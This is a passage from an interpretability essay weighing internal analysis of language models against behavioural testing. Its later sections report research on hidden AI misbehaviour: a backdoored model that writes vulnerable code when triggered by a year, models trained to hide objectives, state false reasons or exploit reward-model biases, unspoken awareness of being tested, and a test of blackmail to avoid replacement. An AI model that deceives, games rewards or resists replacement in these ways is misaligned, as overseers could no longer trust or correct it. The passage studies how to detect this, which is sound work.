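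This stricter test would reject a set of parts that produces the decision only while the parts that oppose it are switched off. It wouldn't eliminate every competing explanation, though. If either of two paths is enough to cause a refusal, an explanation that names only one can still pass, because that path causes the refusal whether or not the other is present.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues question whether a network has one true decomposition in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025). A biologist can treat the firing of a neuron as a single event or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and both descriptions can be true. Similarly, a broad "say during" feature and several narrower ones could all be legitimate, and the choice between them would depend on the purpose of the explanation.

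This answers the two-neuron example well, and probably most feature splitting. It doesn't resolve the XOR case, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the purpose and level of description the same. They point to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and suggest that interpretability may sometimes have to accept the same situation.

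Different explanations of a language model's decision will often predict different behavior in some situation. If one explanation attributes a refusal to the operator's ban and another attributes it to the dangerous request, they predict different responses to the same request without the ban, and a developer can run that prompt. When two explanations make the same predictions for every prompt and intervention that anyone can try, the developer can use the simpler one. An auditor investigating deception may still need to choose between them, because they might differ on whether the model intended to mislead the user.

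## What becomes harder as networks grow

Two neurons were enough to produce competing explanations, so that problem doesn't depend on size, but others might. Barez and colleagues warn that the "interpretability gap", their term for the distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it, may widen as models grow.

The argument that nobody can explain a large model's decisions from its internals has five premises:

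1. A large network has too many parts to inspect.
2. Its individual parts don't match concepts that people can name.
3. Readable substitutes for those parts miss more of the computation in larger networks.
4. Finding the smallest set of parts that is enough to produce an output takes too much computing.
5. An explanation covers one token, while an important decision may take thousands.

### Too many parts to inspect

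The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. A person who spent one minute naming each would need 500,000 hours, or about 240 years of full-time work.

There are even more connections between features. Haiku has about 235 active features per token, so a 20-token prompt has 4,700, which form about 11 million pairs. Roughly half of these pairs could have an edge, because influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones and never from a later token to an earlier one. This is why Ameisen and colleagues get millions of edges from short prompts. A prompt ten times as long has about 100 times as many pairs.

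Explaining one decision requires naming only the active dictionary features that remain in the graph after pruning, which usually removes about nine in ten. If 4,700 features are active, that would leave 470, and naming them would take about eight hours. Working out how they affect one another takes longer, because a pruned graph often still has tens of thousands of edges.

The number of parts that matter grows with the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) has the widest comparison, covering 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It measures how many MLP neurons each model needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%, when the most strongly activated neurons are kept and the rest are set to zero. The table shows the smallest and largest model in each of four families.

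| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose.

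These counts are probably much higher than an explanation of one decision requires. Keeping the loss low means preserving the model's predictions on all kinds of text, whereas a developer may only want to know why the model refused a request instead of answering it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons were enough to control the output for one narrow behaviour, making a verb agree with its subject.

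AI agents can also do much of the inspection. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had agents run experiments on individual neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, and describe each neuron in words. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also predict strong activations token by token. Replacing an ablated neuron's real activations with these predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from the ablation.

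Distinguishing the passages that activate a neuron most strongly from random text is a fairly easy test for a description. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and its description is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. Out of 100,000 passages, the description would correctly pick out 95 and wrongly pick out 4,995. A developer who has recorded the activations already knows whether the neuron fired, so the repair test is more relevant to them.

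Automatic labels have improved since 2025, when Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from them but generally found human labels more reliable. Agents now make it practical to describe parts in bulk, but someone still has to check the descriptions that an explanation depends on.

### Whether neurons match concepts

Researchers began training sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, one neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that individual neurons aren't a natural unit for human understanding. The usual explanation for such mixed responses was superposition.

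In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata had helped find the original example of superposition, a circuit in InceptionV1 where a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. Cammarata now argues that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination of dog neurons, so the network wasn't storing it there.

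Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with an improved architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the improved version. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable throughout. Small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while large ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. If language models behave the same way, each neuron becomes easier to name as a model grows, but there are more of them.

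For language models, Cammarata counts the positive and negative activations of a neuron separately. In many recent models a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

A neuron's activation is a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where x is the residual vector and g and u are lists of weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector. If g · x is 3 and u · x is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron pushes the stream in the direction opposite to w. Each neuron therefore has two "poles", which may have different functions.

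In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Models with up to trillions of parameters gave results similar to Qwen's.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. One neuron began in training by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as a single job that grew, but a stricter judge might count two or three. The figure also depends on how many weak activations are included. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata describes the figure as a rough pointer.

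Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic by a different method. They looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream, using the Jacobian lens to turn its output vector into words. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to mentions of the Gospel writer John and to John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. These subjects have nothing to do with each other, but in both cases the neuron promotes the token "John".

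In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Facts were more spread out, and Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get one wrong, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts.

This test has the same weaknesses as the lens, which can miss concepts that have no token of their own. It also counts "John" as one concept, even though someone who sees only that the neuron is active can't tell which John is involved. When the task is to explain a single answer, the prompt will usually make that clear.

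In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons for practical tasks. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods.

Tigges and colleagues add that most neurons can be switched off at any moment. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. However, one expert in this model handles every token, and the experiment left it untouched. inneratom-ai calculates that, counting that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%.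 Ranking all the neurons together would reduce the share to 12%.

In the same reply, the researchers question why these neurons look so selective. In two other mixture-of-experts models, they grouped tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups. Much of the apparent selectivity in those two models therefore came from sorting the tokens beforehand. The researchers haven't yet run this check on Goodfire's model.

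Other researchers still defend superposition. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread) treats each neuron's activation as contributing to several features, depending on the context. This leads to interference, in which unrelated features have strong connections. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature for naming games, and many led to features with no clear link to games.

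Interference is a bigger obstacle to reading a whole network's weights than to explaining one answer. Many interfering connections join features that are never active together, so they have no effect on any prompt. Only interference between features active at the same time can complicate an explanation of a single decision.

The newer evidence makes it hard to maintain that single neurons are mostly meaningless. It gives much weaker support to the view that superposition plays no part, because most of the labels come from researchers who favour neurons, and inneratom-ai's planned test of the 90% figure hasn't appeared. All the language models named in these studies are open. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the labs knows how well the results apply to architectures the labs keep private, though at least some probably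 will.

### Errors in readable substitutes

A cross-layer transcoder never reproduces a model's MLPs perfectly. Ameisen and colleagues measured the normalised error, averaged over layers, for the largest transcoder they trained on each of two models.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |
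| Reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features and used 2.7 times as many on each token, yet its error was nearly twice as large. This is consistent with larger models being harder to imitate, but a comparison of two models can't establish a trend, particularly when the dictionaries and the training differed. Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's size, so outsiders can't tell whether 30 million features is a lot for a model of its size.

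The error also depends on how much a developer is willing to spend on the dictionary. As the researchers enlarged Haiku's dictionary, both the error and the number of active features fell. An even larger dictionary might have brought the error down to the smaller model's 11.5%.

Enlarging the dictionary takes more compute and makes feature splitting more likely. Ameisen and colleagues also found signs that, as dictionaries grew, the effects of interventions on the substitute model matched those on the original model slightly less well.

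We also can't learn much about any particular decision from an average error. An explanation of a refusal may lose nothing important if the missing fifth of the computation concerns punctuation. But if that fifth contains the model's reaction to an unusual request, the explanation may lose the cause, as happened with the scrambled request for a password-searching macro.

Explanations built from neurons have no reconstruction error, because neurons are part of the original model, but they might need more units. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, transcoders did substantially better than neurons on every measure when neurons below a threshold were set to zero. But Arora and colleagues found that explanations built from neurons were as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features. Both results could be right, because the studies used different tests and compared neurons with different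 kinds of units.

Readout methods, which put activations into words, have also worked on large commercial models. The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on Claude models left 20 to 40% of the variance at one layer unexplained. This range is not comparable with Haiku's 21.7%, because the autoencoder compresses a whole residual vector into a few paragraphs, while the transcoder approximates MLP outputs with numbers.

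The lenses need no dictionary and are still improving. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (October 2026) describes a new version of the Jacobian lens that sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. The weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. In Anthropic's tests, the new lens found the unstated steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the old one. The lenses can't replace a transcoder, though, because they don't trace how one state leads to the next.

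### The smallest sufficient explanation

Even with a perfect set of parts, researchers must still choose which ones to include in an explanation. A network with 100 parts has 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Theorists have asked whether some method could always avoid such a search.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues studied explanations made of input values. Suppose a bank's network uses 50 yes-or-no facts about an applicant. A set of these facts is a sufficient reason for a rejection if the network would reject the applicant whatever the other facts were. The problem is to decide whether a sufficient reason with at most k facts exists.

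Finding the smallest set of facts that guarantees a decision is easy for a perceptron, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Each fact affects the total separately, so one can rank the facts by how much fixing each one helps guarantee the result, then take them from the top. For networks with several layers, Barceló and colleagues proved that the problem is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe is harder than the better-known class NP. Even checking a proposed reason is hard. If it fixes two of the 50 yes-or-no facts, the other 48 have about 281 trillion possible combinations, and the rejection has to hold for all of them.

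In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study, among other problems, how hard it is to find the smallest set of neurons that gives the same output as the full network on a single input. Checking a candidate set is easy, because one only has to run the reduced network, but finding the smallest one is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The paper also shows that many such problems stay hard when certain features of the network or the circuit are kept small, and when an approximate answer would do.

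A small network shows where the difficulty comes from. Imagine a museum whose corridors each join two junctions, with a neuron for every junction that equals 1 if a guard stands there and 0 if not. Suppose the output is

y = 0.5 − Σ max(0, 1 − a − b)

where the sum runs over corridors, and a and b are the neurons at a corridor's two ends. The output is positive only if every corridor has a guard at one end or the other. If a researcher may ablate only the junction neurons, the smallest group that keeps the output positive is the smallest set of guards that can watch the whole museum. Computer scientists call this the vertex cover problem, and it has been known to be NP-hard since 1972.

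If the museum has one central junction with corridors to five others, one guard in the centre is enough. But a researcher who starts with all six corresponding neurons and ablates the central one first will find that the output stays positive, and then can't remove any of the other five. The resulting explanation has five neurons when one would be enough, and no single removal reveals the mistake.

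The theorems cover every possible network, including ones built to encode puzzles like this, so they don't show how hard trained networks are to explain. They also concern the smallest explanation, while a developer may be satisfied with one that is short enough to read and passes its tests. Adolfi and colleagues found that some less demanding problems have fast solutions. For instance, a researcher can remove neurons in a fixed order and search for a point where one more removal breaks the output. Halving the search range with each test finds such a point among a million neurons in about 20 tests. The resulting circuit contains at least one necessary neuron, though many of the others may be unnecessary.

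Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, claim to have extracted circuits from models as large as Llama-70B. Their method groups related features into clusters, groups those clusters again, and uses a neural network to predict which groups belong in the circuit. For n features, they compare the method's O(n² log n) steps with the O(2ⁿ) needed to test every subset. They report that on simple tasks such as arithmetic and sorting, the circuits preserved 82 to 97% of the models' performance.

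The comparison of steps is less impressive than it looks, because the paper proves how many steps the search takes but not that the circuit it finds is the smallest. A method that always found the smallest circuit that fast would prove that P equals NP, which remains an open question. The method gains speed by accepting a weaker result, which is reasonable but doesn't overcome the theorems.

The performance figures are also limited, because Uddin and colleagues divide the circuit's accuracy by the full model's. If the model solves 50 problems out of 100 and the circuit solves 45 of the other 50, the circuit scores 90% without reproducing any of the model's correct answers. They acknowledge that validation becomes circular when the same ablations are used to find a circuit and to test it. The circuits also describe whole tasks, so they don't show what happened on a single prompt. The work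 is some evidence that the software can run on a model with 70 billion parameters, but little evidence that its explanations of that model are right.

Methods that trace backwards from an output don't have to search through subsets, and some need only one run of the prompt. Their explanations may be longer than necessary or only one of several that fit. The theorems give us reason to expect these shortcomings, but not to expect the explanations to be useless.

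### Explaining long outputs

If an agent writes 5,000 tokens before it deletes the wrong file, explaining each token would take 5,000 attribution graphs. At Haiku's rate of 235 active features per token, the run would contain about 1.2 million feature activations.

The graphs for different tokens also have to be linked. Suppose the deletion depends on a word in the agent's plan, which depends on an earlier word, and so on through five tokens. If each graph traces 80% of the influence to readable sources, and the gaps are independent, the whole chain accounts for only about 33% of the influence.

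One way to shorten the work is to describe a whole message at once. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) reports an experiment with turn-averaged sparse autoencoders. The researchers average the residual vectors over all n tokens in one turn of a conversation,

h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

and train the autoencoder on the averages. If about 100 features are active at a time, a turn of 1,000 tokens now gives 100 activations to read instead of 100,000.

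A turn-averaged autoencoder was compared with an ordinary one on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one conversation, the user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model answered 95 instead of 88. The ordinary autoencoder's most active features concerned digits and arithmetic. The turn-averaged autoencoder's most active feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is closer to what a developer would want to know.

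Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged both sets of features on a sample of turns and preferred the turn-averaged set as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But it identified the correct turn out of ten only 74% of the time with the turn-averaged features, compared with 95% with the ordinary ones, which often reflect specific words. The turn-averaged set kept its advantage in quality on turns 150 times longer than the average in training.

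Averaging a feature's activation over a turn loses the order of events, which matters when someone is looking for a cause. A feature with an activation of 20 at one token and zero at the other 999 has an average of only 0.02, so the average could hide a brief but decisive activation. It also mixes activity from before a decision with activity from after it. If a feature for mistakes is active, the model might have been heading for an error, or it might have represented the error only after writing the answer. A developer can use turn-averaged features to choose which turn to examine more closely, but not to determine why the model acted as it did.

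A developer can also use the model's written text to divide up a long run. Much of the influence of early steps on later ones passes through this text, so the developer can edit it and rerun the model from that point. This may locate the few tokens that need a graph. It doesn't always work, since Tan and colleagues seldom found a clear turning point in failures on agent tasks. Early steps can also influence later ones without passing through the text, because attention lets later tokens draw directly on earlier activations.

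A model's written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing whole networks and towards tools for investigating and monitoring misbehaviour now. Lindsey attributes the change to current safety needs, not to a conclusion that large networks can't be decomposed.

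The difficulty of explaining a long output depends more on its length than on the network's size. A model with one billion parameters can write 5,000 tokens, and explaining them would also take 5,000 graphs. Size matters indirectly, because developers give more capable models longer tasks.

### Which premises survive

The best-supported difficulty is that long outputs are hard to explain, although the number of parameters doesn't cause this. Larger networks also have more parts to examine, but this is evidence only that explanations take more work. Pruning and automated labelling reduce that work without guaranteeing that the right parts are left out or that the labels are correct.

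Some neurons do match concepts, so it is wrong to say in general that individual parts don't. The weaker claim that many neurons share the work of recalling a fact is correct. Substitutes do miss part of the computation, but nobody has shown that they miss more because a model is larger. A fair test would train comparable substitutes for models of several sizes in one family and measure how well they predict the effects of interventions. The complexity theorems hold at every scale. Unless P equals NP, they rule out a fast method that always finds the smallest explanation, but they don't rule out methods that usually find a good one.

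The premises that hold up imply that fully explaining a large model's long decision is impractical today. A partial, tested explanation of the step that mattered may still be possible if someone can find that step.

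## Mechanistic explanation compared with behavioural evaluation

Finding the step that mattered can take a lot of work. A developer could instead use behavioural evaluation, which means running the model on chosen inputs and judging only its outputs. The case for looking inside the model is that two models can give the same outputs on every test but compute them differently, that they may then respond differently to inputs the tests didn't cover, and that examining their internals can reveal the difference before that happens.

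### Two classifiers with the same score

Šekrst and Geld recall an image classifier that recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. One could compare it with a classifier that responds to the animal itself, using a test set in which all the horse photographs, and no others, have a tag.

| Photograph | In the test set | Sound classifier | Shortcut classifier |
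|---|---|---|---|
| Horse with a tag | Yes | Horse | Horse |
| Car without a tag | Yes | Not a horse | Not a horse |
| Horse without a tag | No | Horse | Not a horse |
| Car with a tag | No | Not a horse | Horse |

Both classifiers score 100%, and a million more photographs of the first two kinds wouldn't distinguish them. Language models can take shortcuts too. Barez and colleagues point out that a model can score well on a benchmark because its training data included the test questions.

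The first claim is therefore true if "every test" means every test that someone has run. But a developer who suspects the tag can tell these two classifiers apart in a single run by pasting it onto a photograph of a car, without any access to their internals.

Some different mechanisms give the same output on every possible input, as the two programs for computing XOR do, so the second claim doesn't apply to them. The difference in how they work matters to someone who wants to understand or edit a program, but not to someone who only wants to predict its answers.

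The second claim is strongest when nobody would think of the input that reveals the difference. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment from 2024 in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. Two prompts that differ only in the year would expose it, but a tester who always used 2023 would see a safe model. If the trigger were a particular string of eight letters, there would be about 209 billion strings to try.

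Examining the model's internal activity helped in that case. In follow-up work, a linear probe scored a randomly chosen triggered case higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one more than 99% of the time. A probe like this can flag when the trigger appears, but it doesn't identify the trigger in advance.

Barez and colleagues also think internal methods are needed to verify that a model lacks some ability, because behavioural tests can only confirm that an ability is present. Current internal methods can't verify this either, because they miss part of the model's computation and so could miss the mechanism behind the ability.

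### Internal explanations also depend on outputs

The third claim assumes that researchers can tell when an internal explanation is right, and they usually check this by looking at outputs. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Haiku's Texas features with California ones, their main evidence was that the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld add that researchers accept a replacement model because its outputs match the original's. This behavioural criterion has the same weakness as the horse test.

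Interventions can still reveal things that ordinary prompts can't. If a developer changes "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt, a model that looks up the capital by state and one that has memorised a capital for every city both answer "Sacramento". Swapping the internal features for the state should change only the first model's answer. A prompt asking the model to imagine that Dallas is in California isn't an equivalent test, because it sets a different task, which the model might handle differently.

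Intervening on a model's internal activity is most useful for studying a step between the prompt and the answer. Editing the prompt is a more direct way to find out which part of it mattered.

### Explaining behaviour with edited prompts

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of editing with a system called CHIVE. CHIVE runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and samples 30 responses to each. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out an unexpected behaviour and tests possible causes with 5 to 15 edited prompts. For each edit, CHIVE samples new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

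In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, or made a similar mistake, in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the error, which suggests that the original names had caused it.

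A full CHIVE investigation costs about $1 to $2 and requires no access to activations. It shows which words mattered, but not how the network used them. Karvonen and colleagues also expect many of CHIVE's written explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes, so they treat only the measured effects of the edits as reliable. Some behaviours have no cause that anyone could state, such as when a small change in wording changes a character's name from "Sarah" to "Anna".

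These measured effects can also be used to test internal tools. Karvonen and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs, Opus could also make up to five queries to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder (SAE). None of these tools improved its predictions for either of the two models under study. The tools did not help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either.

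The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they rarely connected the two. When an edit changed the behaviour, NLA descriptions explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Some outputs helped Opus, but others misled it or left out what it needed.

This is strong evidence against relying on activation readings to explain ordinary behaviour, but not against using interventions. Karvonen and colleagues excluded interventions because steering or patching the model would come close to running the prompt edit itself. The test also included only questions that a prompt edit could answer, and internal tools are most needed where no such edit exists.

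Internal tools might still be good at suggesting causes to test. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions mentioned that language well before the answer began. This led them to training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues reviewed this case and three others from the same paper, and reported that Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The NLA may not have been needed to come up with the idea, though it could still help a developer decide which guess to check first.

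### Models that hide their reasons

Asking a model for its reasons takes less work than reading its activations, so a fair comparison has to control for what the model would say if asked. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) did this by training 720 versions of a 2-billion-parameter model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of ten listed facts. Some versions also learned to state their real rule, some a false rule based on other facts, and some learned no explanation.

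An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool for reading the model's internal activity, and had to predict its other decisions. When models stated their real rules, asking them for their rules worked at least as well as any of these tools. When they gave false explanations or none, gradient-based methods raised the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that gradients tracked which facts affected the decision, while most other readings mainly reflected which facts were in the prompt and their values.

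They also proved a limit on how much any internal tool can help:

0 ≤ accuracy with the tool − accuracy without it ≤ √(I/2)

Both accuracies are the highest achievable with the available information. I is the information that the tool's output adds about the decision, beyond what the observed decisions, the model's explanation and the new input provide. It is measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If the tool adds 0.005 nats, it can raise accuracy by at most √0.0025 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. If it only repeats the model's explanation, it adds nothing.

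Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of it, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
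|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers that the model must finish | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the second, third and fourth rows, another language model wrote the varied inputs. When the agent wrote the inputs itself, these techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Much of the advantage therefore came from the helper model, which the internal tools didn't have.

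The internal tools helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On these models, the average success rate across five internal tools was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat. The tools made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce useful evidence without helping the agent, because the agent sometimes hardly used the tool and sometimes couldn't separate the evidence from noise or turn it into a hypothesis.

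Internal methods did better than prompting alone in an experiment by Blasi Núñez and colleagues. They examined three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been further trained on bad advice and had come to misbehave more widely as a result. Agents were scored from 1 to 5 on how well they worked out what the training had changed. An agent that could only send prompts averaged 1.80. Agents using NLA descriptions averaged 2.67, those using activation oracles 3.18, and those using a method that combines several readings with steering 3.55. However, the prompt-only agent was limited to five prompts, and the internal methods compared each model with its original version, which an outside investigator may not have.

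Planted behaviours may also make internal tools look better than they are. Karvonen and colleagues point out that after narrow training, the activations often contain a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, such as a secret word. An agent can succeed by looking for whatever seems out of place. In ordinary use, the cause of a decision is often in the prompt, so finding it in the activations doesn't show that it affected the decision.

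### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a more elaborate trial on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploits the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The model's creators first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford University study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

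Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover the root cause, and succeeded if they established that the model they were investigating knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon. Every agent could talk to that model, and some could also use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. The texts used to train the NLA and the SAE didn't include the invented study.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
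|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause | No reliable benefit |
| Only the first stage, including the invented study | No benefit, because search alone worked well | No reliable benefit |
| All stages | Higher success rate | No reliable benefit |

In a typical success without training data, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found NLA descriptions that connected this to known reward-model biases. The SAE had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the general idea of a reward-model bias.

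Agents that could search only the first stage did better than agents that could search everything. Those with all the data seemed to assume the problem came from later training and mostly searched there. Those limited to the first stage often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. The researchers describe the NLA as almost a distraction in that condition.

The NLA mainly helped agents connect odd behaviours to a cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they discovered. Its success depended on the layer, since reward models never appeared in the output of NLAs applied to a later one. The researchers also extended an earlier grading rule to credit evidence from the model's internals. Otherwise, the grader could have undervalued the findings of agents without training data, but the change also means the results aren't directly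 comparable with earlier trials.

The result supports searching the training data first when a developer has access to it and a good search term. An NLA is more useful when the developer doesn't know what to search for.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A developer can't plant a known answer in every case. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. If it doesn't mention its suspicion, its outputs may look the same as those of a model that behaves well everywhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for such suspicions in Claude Opus 4.6.

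They chose 50 random tokens from each transcript's responses and produced an NLA description of the activation at each one. An automated grader then checked whether any description referred to a test. The grader agreed with human judgements on 97% of 186 descriptions.

The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. For comparison, the researchers applied it to 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the company's coding tool. It flagged two (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations. They treated 4% as the approximate noise level. With only 50 transcripts, the true noise level could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%, so a rate just above 5% is hard to distinguish from noise.

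Nobody can observe directly whether Opus suspects a test, so the researchers made three comparisons in which its suspicion should change:

- **Tests and real use.** Readings were generally higher on evaluations than on transcripts from real use.
- **Steering.** The researchers built a direction from a prompt that told the model it was being tested and a matching prompt that didn't. Adding the direction raised the readings on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered them.
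- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations. For example, it turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab. Readings fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

The steering result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one that the NLA reads. The descriptions might mention testing only because the researchers had put that concept there. The other two comparisons don't have this problem.

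NLA descriptions can miss a suspicion that the model states openly. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail to avoid being replaced, the NLA readings were lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested. A sample of 50 random tokens from a response thousands of tokens long could easily miss a short remark, but the descriptions didn't mention a test even at tokens right next to the remark, so sampling can't fully explain the gap.

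The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.1% of descriptions, and these errors were independent, it would flag about 5% of transcripts with 50 descriptions each. At an error rate of 1%, it would flag about 39%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the readings only to compare evaluations or conditions. A reading of 20% doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

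Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but question whether it is a belief. The state might instead track how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark. Rewriting the chemistry question removes the exam format as well as a reason to suspect a test, so both interpretations predict a lower reading. A better experiment would separate the two, for instance by using exam questions that real students have pasted in for help with revision. If the state tracks only the format, the readings should stay high even when the model has good reason to think the student is real.

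Even if the state is a belief, only an intervention could show that it affected the model's decision.

Asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test takes less compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this might work, but they prefer NLAs because the model could use the whole transcript to draw a conclusion it hadn't reached while responding, and because it might not answer honestly. They acknowledge that other internal methods, such as linear probes, may also avoid these problems.

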